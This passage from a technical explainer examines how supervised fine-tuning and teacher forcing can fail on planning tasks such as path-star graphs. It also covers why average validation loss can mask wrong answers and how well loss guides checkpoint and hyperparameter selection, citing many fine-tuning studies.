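*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced the failure. None of 11 training runs succeeded, even with only two paths. When the prompt named the goal before listing the connections and kept each path's connections together in order, every run succeeded with up to five paths. But this version is much easier, because the first node always appears at a fixed distance before the goal. With the connections in random order, moving the goal to the front made no difference.

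Other changes work even when the order is random. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) hid or replaced some of the reference nodes during training. If "35" is hidden in the example above, the model can't use it to look up 62. It can still find 62 by taking one step back from the goal, and that step is part of what it needs to find 35. Hiding nodes therefore removes the shortcut and gives the model an easier version of the hard problem.

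Two of the changes add easier problems without changing the reference prefix. One mixes paths of different lengths in the training data, and the other has the model find the path to a randomly chosen node along the way. Both made small graphs learnable with ordinary teacher forcing, although the shortcut was still available. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard mainly because it can't be learned in stages, and doubts that the same failure will be as serious in more complex tasks.

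Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning. In one experiment, the models first had to list the first and last node of every path in pairs. They learned to list the right nodes but usually couldn't pair them correctly, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Pairing the nodes doesn't require choosing between paths, so the hard part seems to be reconstructing a path from scattered connections.

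This is a good reason not to apply the result directly to SFT, where datasets normally contain both easy and hard problems. But Frydenlund's methods all failed as the graphs got larger, so they don't show that teacher forcing can teach a model to find long paths.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a path models can handle without easier examples. Each model was trained on paths of a single length, with only the first node as the target. A small transformer learned paths of three nodes but not four. This fits the earlier failures, since the shortest paths that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four nodes after the centre. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned paths of five. GPT-5.4, with its hidden reasoning switched off and some solved examples in the prompt, did better than chance on paths of up to seven nodes.

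The failure is therefore less complete than Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, but much larger models gained only a few steps. Learning the method was harder than using it, since models trained on five-node paths could solve some eight-node ones, while models trained directly on eight-node paths only guessed. When the training answers spelled out the backward search, models solved paths of 20 nodes after just 20 training updates.

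### Showing the model its destination

Reference answers can also include information about what comes later in them. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) copied a later part of the path and inserted it before the first node, enclosed in special markers. It mixed these altered examples with ordinary ones and kept the usual loss and teacher forcing.

On graphs with four nodes to predict, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even with 20 paths. The models no longer needed the inserted text when generating answers. On graphs with two paths of nine nodes, accuracy stayed at about 50% with ordinary generation but reached 91% when a model first wrote its own preview of the path. Thankaraj and colleagues also tested models on a standard algorithm for finding groups of connected nodes, with each step written out. On one of the larger problem sizes, accuracy rose from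 27% to 48%.

Multi-token prediction instead changes the objective so that the model has to predict several upcoming tokens at each position, and copying from the previous one is no longer enough. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares this with ordinary training on a tiny graph and finds that predicting two tokens leads a model to reason backwards from the goal. A larger transformer showed similar attention patterns. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several such objectives made ordinary next-token prediction significantly worse, so better planning may come with a higher validation loss.

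### Graphs the model has memorized

In all these experiments, the model reads a new graph in the prompt. The result changes when the model has instead learned the graph during training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models on the individual connections of one enormous graph and on the full paths to some of its end nodes. They then tested the models on the remaining end nodes, whose full paths the models had never seen.

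Transformers and Mamba both succeeded on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. They even learned to predict the first node when it was the only part of the path they trained on. GPT-2 Large had failed under that condition when the graph was in the prompt.

The explanation seems to be that the models represent nodes on the same path close together, so they can match a goal to the first node on its path in one step instead of tracing the whole path. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can't fully explain why this arrangement forms, and their evidence comes from artificial graphs. But the results suggest that a task may be easier to learn when the model already knows the facts it depends on than when each prompt supplies new ones.

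### Evidence from ordinary tasks

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects story writing. In their example, a character betrays a friend and later turns out to be a double agent. An author has to plan the secret before writing the betrayal, but a model under teacher forcing can predict the explanation from the events that come before it. It might therefore learn to write arbitrary twists and explain them afterwards. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

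Their one experiment outside path-finding used three-digit addition. A small transformer learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with standard training, and from fewer still when the digits of the answer were reversed. A milder form of the shortcut may be responsible, because the early digits of a sum give information about the later ones. If two random single digits add up to a number beginning with 1, the second digit is 0 one time in five and never 9. On addition, the model only learned more slowly, whereas the path-star models never learned their task.

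A result on real maths problems also suggests that the reference prefix gives models a shortcut. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) blended each reference token in the model's input with a mixture of tokens based on the model's own predictions, which made the prefix less exact. Compared with ordinary SFT, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points across seven models. Weakening the shortcut would produce such a gain, but so might less exposure bias or the general regularising effect that Schmidt described. Even if the shortcut accounts for the whole gain, it lowers accuracy on these problems by only a few percentage points, far less than the total failure on path-star graphs.

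## Why the average loss hides wrong answers

On path-star graphs, all of the model's uncertainty falls on one token, and averaging the loss over the path makes that uncertainty look small. The same can happen in any long answer whose correctness depends on a few tokens. It would happen even if the model's own prefixes were as good as the reference ones.

### Five tokens out of 500

Suppose the correctness of a 500-token answer depends only on getting five tokens right, such as the figures in a calculation. If the model gives each of those five a probability of 0.99, it answers correctly about 95% of the time ($0.99^5$). If those probabilities fall to 0.5, it answers correctly about 3% of the time. The total loss rises by $5 \ln(0.99/0.5)$, or about 3.4 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.007 nats per token.

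Slightly better predictions of the wording would more than offset this. If the loss on each of the other 495 tokens falls by 0.02 nats, that removes 9.9 nats in total, so the average loss still falls by 0.013. A developer might see the average fall from 0.300 to 0.287 while the success rate collapses. Adding up the loss over the whole answer, as in the KL identity, doesn't reveal the problem either, because the total also falls. The model is closer to the data overall because it matches the wording better.

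The result doesn't depend on there being exactly five decisive tokens. If $S$ is the product of the decisive tokens' probabilities, and therefore the success rate, the change in per-token loss over $T$ tokens is

$$\Delta\,\text{loss} = \frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{after}}}.$$

Halving the success rate on 500-token answers raises the loss by 0.0014 nats per token, whether the answer hinges on five tokens or fifty.

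Token accuracy may not change, since a correct token with a probability of 0.51 is still the top prediction. A program that always picks the most probable token would still write the correct answer. But if the probability of one decisive token falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and a wrong token becomes more probable, the program gets the answer wrong every time, even though the average loss rises by less than 0.0001 nats per token.

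### How few tokens decide an answer

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, tested how many tokens matter in this way. They took models' correct solutions to GSM8K problems, replaced one token with the model's second choice, and let the model finish from there. They then repeated this with its third choice, and called the original token critical if both versions ended in a wrong answer.

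| Model | Critical tokens | Share of these that are numbers | Average probability, critical tokens | Average probability, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | over 80% | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6% | over 70% | 0.697 | 0.631 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.8% | over 50% | 0.525 | 0.532 |

A typical Qwen2.5-7B solution has 222 tokens, of which about 17 are critical, meaning that a mistake there would ruin the solution. The model is no less sure of those 17 than of the rest, so a developer couldn't find them by looking for high losses. The model doesn't necessarily make mistakes on critical tokens often.

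Decisive tokens may stand out more when a problem is beyond the model's training. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes a model doing arithmetic on numbers longer than those it trained on. The model was much less certain at the few tokens where it handled the extra digits, and whenever it got one of them wrong, its final answer was wrong too.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The researchers had the base models write solutions to competition problems, then checked which token the trained version preferred at each position. The top choices differed at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. If those solutions had been the reference answers, the trained model's token accuracy would have been 96% to 99%. That score would suggest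 the two models are nearly identical, although the trained model solves clearly more problems.

Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, and the base model then matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed, because both models always picked their most probable token, so the swaps reproduced the trained model's text. The more informative result came from the control, where swapping in random plausible tokens instead did no better than leaving the base model alone.

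The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, avoided this problem by sampling tokens and swapping them between a base model and its trained version only where the two models' predictions differed substantially. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, swapping in about 38 of the trained model's tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Swapping about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered its accuracy to 8%, though most of those tokens looked reasonable on their own. A more heavily trained version, which scored 45%, needed about 280 swaps per answer.

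Even the first word of an answer can affect whether a model gets it right. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a small Qwen3 model that solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. The base model solved 18.4% when it used the trained model's choice at about 4% of positions, and 13.2% when it was only forced to begin with "Alright". If the base model had given that word a probability of one in a thousand, the loss on the word would have been 6.9 nats, which adds only about 0.002 nats per token to the average over an answer of its usual length.

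These percentages include only the borrowed tokens, but each borrowed token also changes the text that follows. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, average length nearly doubled, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. A few choices can therefore redirect an answer, and the other 96% of tokens differ from what the base model would have written on its own. The share of tokens that need replacing also varies between models. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that replacing about 4% of tokens, chosen by how strongly the models disagreed, worked better than replacing 25% at random. For a pair of Llama models, though, closing most of the gap required replacing about 20%.

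### Giving some tokens more weight

The training objective gives every token the same weight. Shen and colleagues argue that easy, common tokens therefore use up most of the training and drown out the rare ones that decide whether the reasoning is correct. They describe the easy tokens as having the larger gradients, the signals that adjust the model's weights. For a single token, the opposite is true. If $z_v$ is the raw score that the model gives token $v$ before converting scores into probabilities, the gradient is

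$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t],$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss at position $t$ and the last term is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. A reference token with a probability of 0.99 has its score pushed up with a strength of 0.01, and one at 0.5 with a strength of 0.5. The easy tokens dominate because there are so many of them. In the example above, 495 tokens at 0.9 would exert a combined push of 49.5, against 2.5 from the five decisive tokens at 0.5.

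Ruan and colleagues trained on the critical tokens alone. Compared with ordinary SFT, this raised average accuracy on 11 maths tests from 52.8% to 59.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 38.7% to 39.2% for Llama 3.1-8B. Weighting all tokens equally can evidently waste much of the training, at least for some models. But finding the critical tokens required generating alternative endings for every token in thousands of solutions and checking their answers, and the teacher-forced loss doesn't contain that information.

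### A model that writes noise

Maximum likelihood also penalises a model much more for giving a reference answer too little probability than for writing rubbish. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, illustrate this with an extreme case, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model $p$ and a model $q$ that produces only noise, and combine them so that each output comes from $p$ 1% of the time and from $q$ 99% of the time. For any reference answer $y$,

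$$-\ln\big[0.01\,p(y) + 0.99\,q(y)\big] \;\le\; -\ln p(y) + \ln 100.$$

The combined model writes noise 99 times out of 100, yet its loss is at most 4.6 nats per answer higher than the good model's, or 0.009 nats per token for a 500-token answer. Giving a single reference token a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the loss, three times that 4.6-nat maximum.

Teacher forcing explains why the penalty is so small. Suppose the noise consists of tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the good model's loss is 0.3 nats per token. At the first position, the combined model puts most of its probability on noise, so nearly all of the 4.6-nat penalty arises there. The program then supplies the first reference token, which is about 37,000 times more likely to come from the good model than from the noise. This shifts the odds from 99 to 1 against the good model to about 370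 to 1 in its favour, so the remaining 499 predictions are almost as good as the good model's. When the combined model generates an answer on its own, the first token is usually noise, and so are the tokens after it.

Replacing the noise with good answers that the model has memorised also raises the loss by at most 4.6 nats, but at least 99% of the outputs are now good. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore differ almost completely in how often they answer well.

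SFT wouldn't normally produce either model, because removing the noise would lower the loss by up to 4.6 nats per answer, and training should find such an easy improvement. But smaller flaws of the same kind would raise the loss even less. If a model writes noise 10% of the time, the noise adds at most 0.0002 nats per token.

### Right and wrong answers with the same loss

The loss penalises all answers other than the reference only as a group, because whatever probability they receive isn't available for the reference.

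In the pens problem, the model gave the reference answer "36 − 6 = 30" a probability of 0.27. Suppose it gave another 0.25 to "12 × 3 − 6 = 30", which is also correct. A sampled answer would then be right 52% of the time. If that 0.25 went to "38 − 6 = 32" instead, a sampled answer would be right only 27% of the time. The reference tokens would have the same probabilities, so the loss would still be 0.26 nats per token, and token accuracy would still be 80%.

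More validation examples like this one would reveal the difference only if some had the other correct answer as their reference. A developer could find the difference by generating answers and checking whether they equal 30.

### Correct answers in other words

The loss can also make a model look worse than it is. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the SFT objective as comparing the model with a target that gives the reference token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. So "twelve times three" counts as a mistake where the reference has "three times twelve", even though the two are equal.

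Suppose two models answer a question whose reference answer has 50 tokens and follows a fixed house style. The first model is always right but spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 phrasings, one of which is the reference. Its loss is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which is 0.14 per token. The second model has learned the house style perfectly but gets the one important figure right only half the time. Its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is 0.014 per token, so the less reliable model has a tenth of the loss. Theis and colleagues describe a similar case in which a program that stores enough training images can produce convincing images but gives new ones a very low probability.

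In real data, much of the loss comes from wording. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro to label tokens in reference answers as essential to the reasoning or as interchangeable wording. A small Qwen3 model usually gave the essential tokens high probabilities, while the low-probability tokens were mostly wording. Ruan and colleagues found that critical tokens are no easier to predict than others, but they used solutions that the models had written by always choosing their top prediction, which contained none of the surprising phrases that another author would use.

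Liu and colleagues then trained models only on tokens whose probability was above a threshold. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, ordinary SFT on 2,000 examples lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 82.5% to 55.4%, while the selective version raised it to 87.6%. Training a model to imitate someone else's wording can apparently make it much less accurate. Selective training helped other model families much less. For Llama 3.1-8B, average accuracy over five tests rose from 26.7% to 27.0%.

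SFT may also teach models to avoid valid alternatives. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (Rahman and Pokharel, 2026) proves a version of this for a system that scores a list of candidate outputs, such as database queries. When only one candidate counts as the reference, training lowers the score of every other candidate in proportion to its probability, even if that candidate is valid. SFT does the same to the scores of individual tokens, as the gradient formula above shows.

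That holds for one example at a time. In a large and varied dataset, a phrase that loses probability in one example is often the reference in another, and at the optimum the model uses each phrase as often as it appears in the references. The lost probability matters more when the model trains on a small dataset many times, because it keeps seeing the same wording for each prompt.

Liu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, collecting several reference answers per prompt, and got mixed results with three. Accuracy improved slightly on one maths test and fell from 34.1% to 33.5% on a set of difficult science questions. Rahman and Pokharel instead train on the total probability of all valid candidates, which requires a way to recognise valid answers. A program can often check database queries by running them, but most prose has no equivalent test.

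### Coverage and repeated attempts

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different summary of the same probabilities. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability of a reference answer in the data and $Q(y \mid x)$ its probability under the model. They define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim P}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

which is the share of reference answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than they are in the data. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If an answer has a probability of 0.5 in the data and 0.01 under the model, the ratio is 50, so it counts as a failure at $N = 16$ but not at $N = 100$.

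Coverage is meant for cases where a model gets $N$ attempts and a checker keeps the best one. An answer that the model gives ten times less often than it should is still likely to turn up within a few dozen attempts, but one that it gives a billion times less often is effectively out of reach. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer should appear and how often the model gives it, so a few out-of-reach cases can dominate the average, while coverage counts how many such cases there are.

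For example, suppose each prompt has one correct answer. Model A gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of prompts and $e^{-50}$ on the rest. Model B gives it a probability of $e^{-3}$, about 5%, on every prompt. The KL divergence is 5 nats for A and 3 for B, which favours B. But with 16 attempts, A solves 90% of the prompts and B solves 56%. At $N = 16$, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so coverage ranks them correctly. It overstates B's failure rate, which is 44%, because an answer with a probability just below 1/16 still has a fair chance of appearing in 16 attempts.

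A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence over whole answers divided by $\ln N - 1$. But with a divergence of 2 nats, this bound guarantees a failure share of at most 10% only when $N$ is more than a billion attempts.

Their main experiment uses graphs whose nodes are arranged in layers, and the model has to find a path from the first layer to the last. Each graph has four valid paths, and a hidden rule determines which one is the reference. Where there is a choice of nodes, the rule in 90% of the graphs picks odd-numbered nodes in odd-numbered layers and even-numbered nodes in even-numbered layers. In the other 10%, it does the opposite. The prompt contains enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but the calculation is too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

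KL divergence kept falling during fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model gave more and more of its probability to the path that was right for the common kind of graph. For a simplified calculation of the trade-off, suppose a model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and divides its probability between the two candidate paths.

| Probability of the common kind's path | KL divergence | Success in 1 attempt | In 4 | In 8 | In 12 |
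|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 0.33 nats | 82% | 93% | 96% | 97% |

The model with the lower KL divergence does much better with one attempt, about equally well with four, and worse with more. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the two measures predicted success about equally well for small $N$, while coverage did better for large $N$. The experiment therefore gives no reason to distrust the loss when a model gets only one attempt. It matters more for developers who plan to sample many answers or to continue with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

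Chen and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood, the objective used in SFT, can produce good coverage even when KL divergence over whole answers is large. In a second graph experiment, they trained models on paths with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage barely changed. A small share of the graphs were too hard to learn. Each of these added more to the KL divergence as the paths got longer, but their share of the prompts stayed the same.

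Developers can't compute coverage directly, because they don't know the data's true probabilities. But they can compare two models by counting the held-out answers to which one model gives at least $N$ times the other's probability. This count uses the same teacher-forced probabilities as the validation loss, so some of the information missing from the loss is lost only in the averaging. Coverage of whole answers still treats a correct answer in unfamiliar words as a different answer. For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest a version based only on the final answer. Computing it would require adding up the probabilities of all the ways a model could reach that answer.

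## Whether validation loss picks the model that answers best

Even if validation loss is a poor measure of how well a model answers, it may still be good enough for choosing between models. Fine-tuning usually leaves a developer with many candidates, because each training run saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and developers often repeat a run with different settings. Choosing the candidate with the lowest loss takes little work, since nobody has to generate or grade any answers. The previous section's examples show that this can pick a bad model, and several research groups have tested how well it works in practice.

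### Answers that improve while the loss gets worse

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that validation loss began to rise after one pass through the demonstrations, usually a sign of overfitting. Further passes still improved human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict those ratings. OpenAI trained for 16 passes and chose its final SFT models by reward-model score.

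In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Held-out perplexity rose as the answers got better, so they used 50 held-out prompts to choose checkpoints by hand, picking ones from between the fifth and tenth of 15 passes through the data.

*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) suggests how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 4,000 examples and had it answer 100 held-out prompts after each pass over the data. They kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate after correcting for length. On a separate benchmark, this checkpoint had a win rate of 29.8%, compared with 16.5% for what appears to be the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

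All three projects trained repeatedly on a small dataset, which tends to make a model overconfident. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at each position. Early in training, it picks the right one 70% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.61 nats. Later, it is right 75% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. The average loss rises to 1.16 nats even though the model makes fewer mistakes, because the loss on each mistake is now 4.6 nats.

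Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in pretraining, which they report in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens and tracked its loss on the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions. Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both, but faster on the wrong options. Accuracy kept improving because the model's answer is simply the option with the lowest loss. Ni and colleagues suspect that overconfidence does little harm in generated text either, because the model is often overconfident about tokens that don't affect the result, but they didn't test this.

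### Choosing a checkpoint from one run

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much accuracy a developer loses by choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They used 75 training runs on open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each run trained on roughly 2,700 maths or commonsense examples, usually for about three passes but sometimes nine, and saved 10 to 31 checkpoints. In a typical run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the worst.

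Chang and colleagues compared four ways to choose a checkpoint from a training run. The simplest is to keep the last one. Another picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. A third has every checkpoint answer the validation questions and picks the most accurate. The fourth, "agreement", picks the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among the run's checkpoints, so it needs no reference answers. The researchers then scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions.

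Across the 75 runs, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32). The difference is small, about ten of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, but the developer would have done better by keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation data.

The next table covers the 60 maths runs, 12 new commonsense runs, and 12 of the GSM8K runs with a larger set of validation questions. It gives the difference from the last checkpoint in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

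| Rule | Maths, about 300 validation examples | Commonsense, 1,024 questions | GSM8K, 1,024 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to +1.36) |
| Most accurate answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to +1.34) |
| Agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) | +0.03 (−0.28 to +0.39) |

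Both rules that use generated answers did better than choosing by validation loss, by 0.7 to 0.9 points in maths and by just over a point in commonsense. Neither was clearly better than using the last checkpoint. The commonsense result is the most convincing because Chang and colleagues fixed their procedure before training those models. In the third column every interval includes zero, so choosing by validation loss doesn't always lower accuracy.

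In maths, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 gave an improvement of 0.32 points when checkpoints were chosen by accuracy, but only 0.05 points, too little to distinguish from zero, when they were chosen by loss. This suggests that the two rules fail for different reasons. A set of 32 answers already contains thousands of tokens, enough to measure the loss fairly precisely, but even a precise loss is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Choosing by accuracy uses the right quantity, but the measurement is very noisy. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of questions, the measured difference between them has a standard error of 5.6 points on 32 questions and 1.8 points on 305. Detecting a true difference of 0.76 points in a single run would take about 7,000 questions.

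The same noise can make a chosen checkpoint look better than it is. Chang and colleagues split each test set in half and picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other. So if a developer tries every checkpoint on a benchmark and reports the best score, most of the gain over the last checkpoint is luck.

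These averages cover very different runs. In maths, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy beat using the last one in 9 of the 19 combinations of model and training set-up, and did worse in the other 10. All the runs were short and used small datasets, and the models always generated the most probable token.

### Choosing the settings for a run

Validation loss did much better in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), where the candidates were separate runs with different settings. O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the AI company Baseten, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks from four Baseten customers. Each of the 224 runs made one pass over 5,000 examples. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per update. Some runs trained all the weights, and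 others used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. An automated judge built with the customer then graded each model's answers to 200 held-out prompts.

With the model, dataset and training method held fixed, runs with lower validation loss tended to give better answers. The rank correlation between loss and answer quality was −0.88 for Qwen3-8B with LoRA and −0.38 for Qwen3-8B with all weights trained, where −1 would mean that loss ranked the runs perfectly by quality. The two Llama groups fell within that range. If loss and quality followed a normal distribution, the run with the lower loss would be the better of a random pair about 85% of the time at −0.88 and about 63% of the time at −0.38, compared with 50% by chance.

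The customers' data probably made validation loss look more useful than it would be elsewhere. To produce a training example, a model drafted an answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised the draft until it passed. The judge that graded the fine-tuned models used the same criteria, so imitating the reference answers more closely brought a model closer to what the judge rewarded. O'Neill and colleagues call this the main caveat of their study. Ordinary datasets contain mediocre and inconsistent answers, and a model can lower its loss by imitating those too.

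Loss was a worse guide for comparing models from different families. Across nine pretrained models that hadn't yet been fine-tuned, its correlation with answer quality was only −0.35. The correlation was negative on every task within the Qwen3 family and within the Llama family, but on some tasks the Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen3 models of the same size and gave worse answers. There were only three Llama models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

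The mismatch may arise partly because the two model families divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign equal probability to an answer, for a total loss of 30 nats. If one splits the answer into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their per-token losses are 0.30 and 0.24, even though they predict the answer equally well. O'Neill and colleagues instead describe the mismatch as a gap between fitting text and behaving well.

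Losses on different datasets aren't comparable either. The average answer was about twenty times as long in one customer's data as in another's, and datasets with more tokens ended with a higher loss per token. The dataset explained most of the variation in final loss, while the learning rate and batch size explained very little.

### Training for longer

O'Neill and colleagues also compared separate training runs of one, two, four and eight passes over the data. In every combination of model, task and training method, validation loss was lowest by about the second pass and then rose until the eighth, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But the judge's scores held steady or improved through all eight passes, as OpenAI's ratings had in 2022. A developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have kept a model that the judge rated no better than the eight-pass one, and sometimes worse.

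Stopping early did have a benefit that the judge's scores didn't measure. In about half the combinations, extra passes lowered the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows general instructions, such as limits on length or format. Qwen3-8B scored 78% on IFEval before fine-tuning. With all its weights trained on one customer's task, it scored 73% after two passes and 34% after eight.

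Validation loss does not measure this damage. In one further comparison, O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes with either a constant learning rate or one that fell gradually to a low level. The constant-rate run ended with a slightly lower validation loss (0.13 nats, against 0.14), but it scored only 15% on IFEval, against 39% for the other run, and also did worse on the customer's task. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows that two models with nearly the same loss can perform very differently.

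The learning rate is also relevant to the advice to keep the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues lowered the rate steadily in all their main runs, which lets a model settle towards the end. When O'Neill and colleagues held a very high rate constant, validation loss ended between 1.7 and 5.0 nats above its lowest point in the same run. They didn't grade those final models, but a rise that large suggests training had become unstable. Validation loss is good for detecting such failures, and a developer who always kept the last checkpoint without checking the loss would miss them.

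### Comparing different training methods

So far all the candidates were trained to imitate reference answers. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with two methods that train a model on text it has generated. The first was reinforcement learning, which in the paper's coding experiments rewarded a program for passing all its tests. The second was a new method, energy-based fine-tuning, which compares the meaning of the model's text with that of the reference.

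In the coding experiments, the new method stops at many points in a reference answer and has the model write four continuations of eight tokens each. A frozen copy of the original model reads each continuation along with everything before it. The program records the copy's internal activity at three depths and turns it into a long list of numbers, $\phi$, called features. It does the same for the next eight tokens of the reference answer. Training then tries to make the average features of the model's continuations match those of the reference. With $n$ continuations, the reward for continuation $\hat{y}_j$ is

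$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat{y}_j)^\top \phi(y) \;-\; \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} \phi(\hat{y}_j)^\top \phi(\hat{y}_{j'}),$$

where $y$ is the reference continuation. The first term is large when the two sets of features are similar, so a continuation in different words can still earn a high reward. The second term subtracts the continuation's similarity to the model's other attempts. As Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues explain in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a blog post about the method, this stops the model from writing the same thing every time. Feature matching needs no tests or grader, only reference text.

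They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 100,000 programming questions with Python solutions. HumanEval and MBPP test Python programming. MultiPL-E translates the HumanEval problems into other programming languages, and they used eight of those languages. These are the results when the model always output the most probable next token.

| Training | Validation loss | Overall accuracy | HumanEval | MBPP | Other languages |
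|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 48.4% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 50.6% |
| SFT | 0.289 | 48.3% | 45.7% | 57.6% | 46.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.774 | 53.5% | 45.1% | 62.3% | 53.1% |
| Feature matching | 0.207 | 54.8% | 49.4% | 65.0% | 52.4% |

SFT lowered the loss by about 14% without changing overall accuracy, while reinforcement learning more than doubled the loss but raised accuracy by five points. A developer choosing between those two models by loss would pick the less accurate one. Feature matching had both the lowest loss and the highest accuracy, so accurate answers don't require a high loss.

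SFT left the overall score unchanged, but it changed the scores on the separate tests. It raised accuracy a great deal on HumanEval, lowered it slightly on MBPP, and lowered it by four points on the eight other languages. (The scores for SFT and feature matching don't average exactly to the overall figures, probably because the best run differed from test to test.) The training and validation data contained only Python, so the validation loss couldn't show that the model was getting worse at Java or Rust. The original model also did better on the translated problems than on the Python originals, which suggests that some of its failures on HumanEval had more to do with the form of its output than with its programming ability.

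When Jelassi and colleagues trained on raw Python files instead, SFT and feature matching finished with almost identical losses (0.501 and 0.499), but feature matching had higher overall accuracy, 54.8% compared with 50.4% for SFT. They couldn't use reinforcement learning on these files because the files came with no tests.

In translation, by contrast, reinforcement learning produced worse output than SFT. Its validation loss was again much higher (2.454 against 1.782), and it scored lower on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality (0.697 against 0.717). After some translations, the model added versions in other languages that nobody had asked for. A large rise in loss after reinforcement learning can therefore accompany better or worse answers, and finding out which requires evaluating the answers themselves.

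Feature matching reached a lower validation loss than SFT, even though SFT is designed to minimise that loss. Most of the feature-matching runs also included a small amount of the SFT loss, but the runs without it still reached about 0.25, compared with 0.289 for SFT. Jelassi and colleagues explain that when a model is already close to the data, their objective approximates the KL divergence between whole continuations. Training on varied continuations might also lower the loss by reducing overfitting, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

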